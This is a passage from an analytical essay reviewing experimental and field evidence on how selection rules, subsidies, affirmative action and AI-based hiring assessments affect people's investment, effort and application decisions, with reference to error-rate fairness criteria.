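Most of the improvement came from equalising the costs, which raised investment among purple workers by between 43 and 70 percentage points. A gap of about 30 points still remained in two of the three sets of sessions. Similarly, if a fund halved B's training costs, B's base rate might stay below A's for some time because employers and applicants would remember the earlier difference.

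The subsidies removed most of the remaining gap while they lasted. After the two shorter ones ended, the gap returned to 32 and 24 points. Dianat and colleagues conclude that a longer policy has more lasting benefits, since the difference in investment after the long subsidy was not statistically significant. That conclusion seems weakly supported, because the gap in the long-subsidy sessions was only 8 points before the subsidy and 13 points after it. Employers also hired 63% of purple workers both before and after the subsidy, so the hiring gap narrowed only because they hired fewer green workers.

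The shorter subsidies had no lasting effect, apparently because they changed employers' hiring decisions but not their beliefs about whether workers had invested. In each round, Dianat and colleagues asked employers how likely it was that the worker had invested, and paid them for accurate answers. During the short subsidies, employers' estimates were high enough to justify hiring a purple worker without the subsidy in fewer than half of cases, compared with 67% during the long subsidy.

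Workers also acted on their beliefs, which matters for the assumption that people know the rule. Across workers and employers, 85% of choices were the best response to the player's stated beliefs, but only 73% were the best response to the published record. Purple workers expected more jobs than the record suggested, which helps explain why so many invested. Publishing error rates might therefore change behaviour less than the models imply if people discount the figures or expect conditions to change.

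This game had no test, so a worker's chance of getting the job, p, was the same with or without investment, and the TPR always equalled the FPR. Workers had a reason to invest only because a job was worth 800 tokens to someone who had invested and 200 to someone who had not. This is the version of the investment condition in which acceptance is worth more to qualified people. The expected return from investing, before its cost, was 600 × p. When workers faced equal costs, investing cost 400 tokens, so it was worthwhile only if p was above two-thirds.

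That feature limits what we can learn from the experiment about fairness criteria. Without a test, error-rate balance and demographic parity are the same requirement, so the results cannot help a regulator choose between them. The same feature also explains why the subsidies encouraged investment here, while accepting more people can discourage it in Coate and Loury's model. In this game, a guaranteed job gave workers the strongest possible reason to invest.

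### Effort in a contest and at work

Field studies involve real effort, but they are less directly related to error rates. In *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022) paid students in grades 5 to 8 based on how well they did in a mathematics exam relative to their competitors. Some students competed under rules that favoured a disadvantaged group. The researchers recorded how much the students used a study website before the exam.

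Most of the disadvantaged students studied more and did better in the exam when the rules favoured them, but the ablest of them did worse. Cotton and colleagues explain the overall improvement by saying that the students were less discouraged. A student who has almost no chance of a prize gains little by studying, and a lower bar makes a prize attainable. The ablest students' decline fits the same reasoning, since a student who can now win a prize without much work has less reason to study.

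The same two effects produce the hump in Coate and Loury's workers' curve. The study is good evidence that people respond to where the cut-off is set and not just to the size of the reward. It also suggests that a single figure for a group can hide opposite responses among its members. A regulator who lowered B's cut-off from 1.73 to 0.84 might encourage most of B's members but discourage a few who were sure to score well.

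The contest tests the link between a selection rule and investment, but it cannot show how people would respond to error-rate balance. Prizes went to the students who did best relative to others, so no fixed standard made a student qualified, and there were no true or false positive rates to balance. Preparing for one exam is also a much smaller commitment than taking a degree.

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2016), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied effort after hiring. They followed cashiers in a French grocery chain who worked with different managers on different days, on nearly random schedules. According to NBER's *Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance* (2017), the sample came from new cashiers on six-month trial contracts in 34 stores. The researchers measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people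 pair words or images.

On days with a biased manager, minority cashiers were absent more often, spent less time at work, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Other cashiers did not show these changes. Minority cashiers did significantly better than the others when their managers were unbiased, but the two groups performed equally well when averaged over all days, so a chain that looked only at the averages would not have detected a problem.

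Glover and colleagues think the likely reason is that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. In the investment condition, by contrast, people hold back because they expect a rejection. The study does not measure anyone's chance of acceptance, so it cannot show whether equal error rates would have helped. But it matters for an audit that uses job performance as the true outcome. If some cashiers performed worse because of their managers, the employer's records would list capable people as unqualified and understate the minority group's base rate. Having someone else reassess their work would not correct this, because the work really was slower.

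### Who applies, and to whom

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. One part of the research compared applicants who expected an AI to assess them with applicants who expected a human. The gap between women's and men's application completion rates was smaller with AI. A survey suggested that more women finished partly because they expected less bias from the AI.

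This result fits the application conditions if people act on the error rates they expect. Suppose finishing an application takes time and effort worth 2,500 and the job is worth 10,000. A qualified woman who thinks she has only a 20% chance of getting the job with a human evaluator expects a return of 2,000 and gives up. If she thinks she has a 40% chance with the AI, she expects 4,000 and finishes. The actual TPR might be 80% in both cases. The experiment therefore tests the link between beliefs and applications, but cannot show whether women respond to the actual error rates. Completion rates also leave out people who never started an application.

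More applications from women may not benefit them. If the AI were in fact less accurate for women than the human evaluators, its better reputation would lead more qualified women to spend time on applications that it then rejected. Avery and colleagues give some grounds for optimism. They found that the gap between human evaluators' assessments of men and women, which disadvantaged women, closed when the evaluators saw the AI's scores. They also estimate that the AI would have to be substantially biased against women before using it reduced gender diversity.

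A newer trial concerns interviews that applicants record without an interviewer present. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, find that recruiters' assessments suffer from several cognitive biases that the AI's do not. They also think that the AI picks up soft skills and potential that people overlook. If that is right, AI assessment could raise the TPR by recognising qualified applicants whom recruiters would have missed. However, a higher assessment cannot establish this without the true outcomes of the rejected applicants.

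Bans on affirmative action are a rougher test of how applicants respond to acceptance rates, since a ban can lower a group's chances of admission without much changing the value of a place. Card and Krueger (2005), in *Would the Elimination of Affirmative Action Affect Highly Qualified Minority Applicants?*, found that after California and Texas ended affirmative action in university admissions, highly qualified black and Hispanic students remained just as likely to send their test scores to selective state universities. Bleemer (2022), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, found that California's ban deterred thousands of qualified underrepresented minority students from applying to the University of California.

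These findings may be compatible. The strongest students could expect a place with or without affirmative action, so the ban hardly changed their incentive to apply, while it reduced the chances of students closer to the admission cutoff by more. But a ban can also make people feel unwelcome, which would reduce applications even if their chances of admission stayed the same. Neither study separates the chances of qualified applicants from those of unqualified ones, which a test of error-rate balance would require.

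Evidence on employment is harder still to interpret. Feltovich and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Myers, which suggests that after the ban, minority employment in California fell sharply compared with the rest of the country. Such a fall could mean that fewer people applied, that employers rejected more applicants, or both.

The type of assessor can also change what applicants do after they have decided to apply. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports experiments in which people who expected an AI to assess them emphasised their analytical qualities and played down their intuition and emotions, because they believed that an AI gives analytical qualities more weight. This response to a presumed rule involves no investment in skills.

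Hiding intuition from an AI assessor could still alter the error rates. If a job requires intuition, qualified applicants who hide it will score lower than they would have with a human interviewer, and the true positive rate (TPR) will fall. If one group is more inclined to hide it than another, a test that was equally accurate for both may no longer be. An employer that replaces its interviewers with an AI therefore cannot rely on error rates calculated from old interviews, even if the AI would have scored all of them correctly. It needs to measure the rates again among people who know that an AI will assess them.
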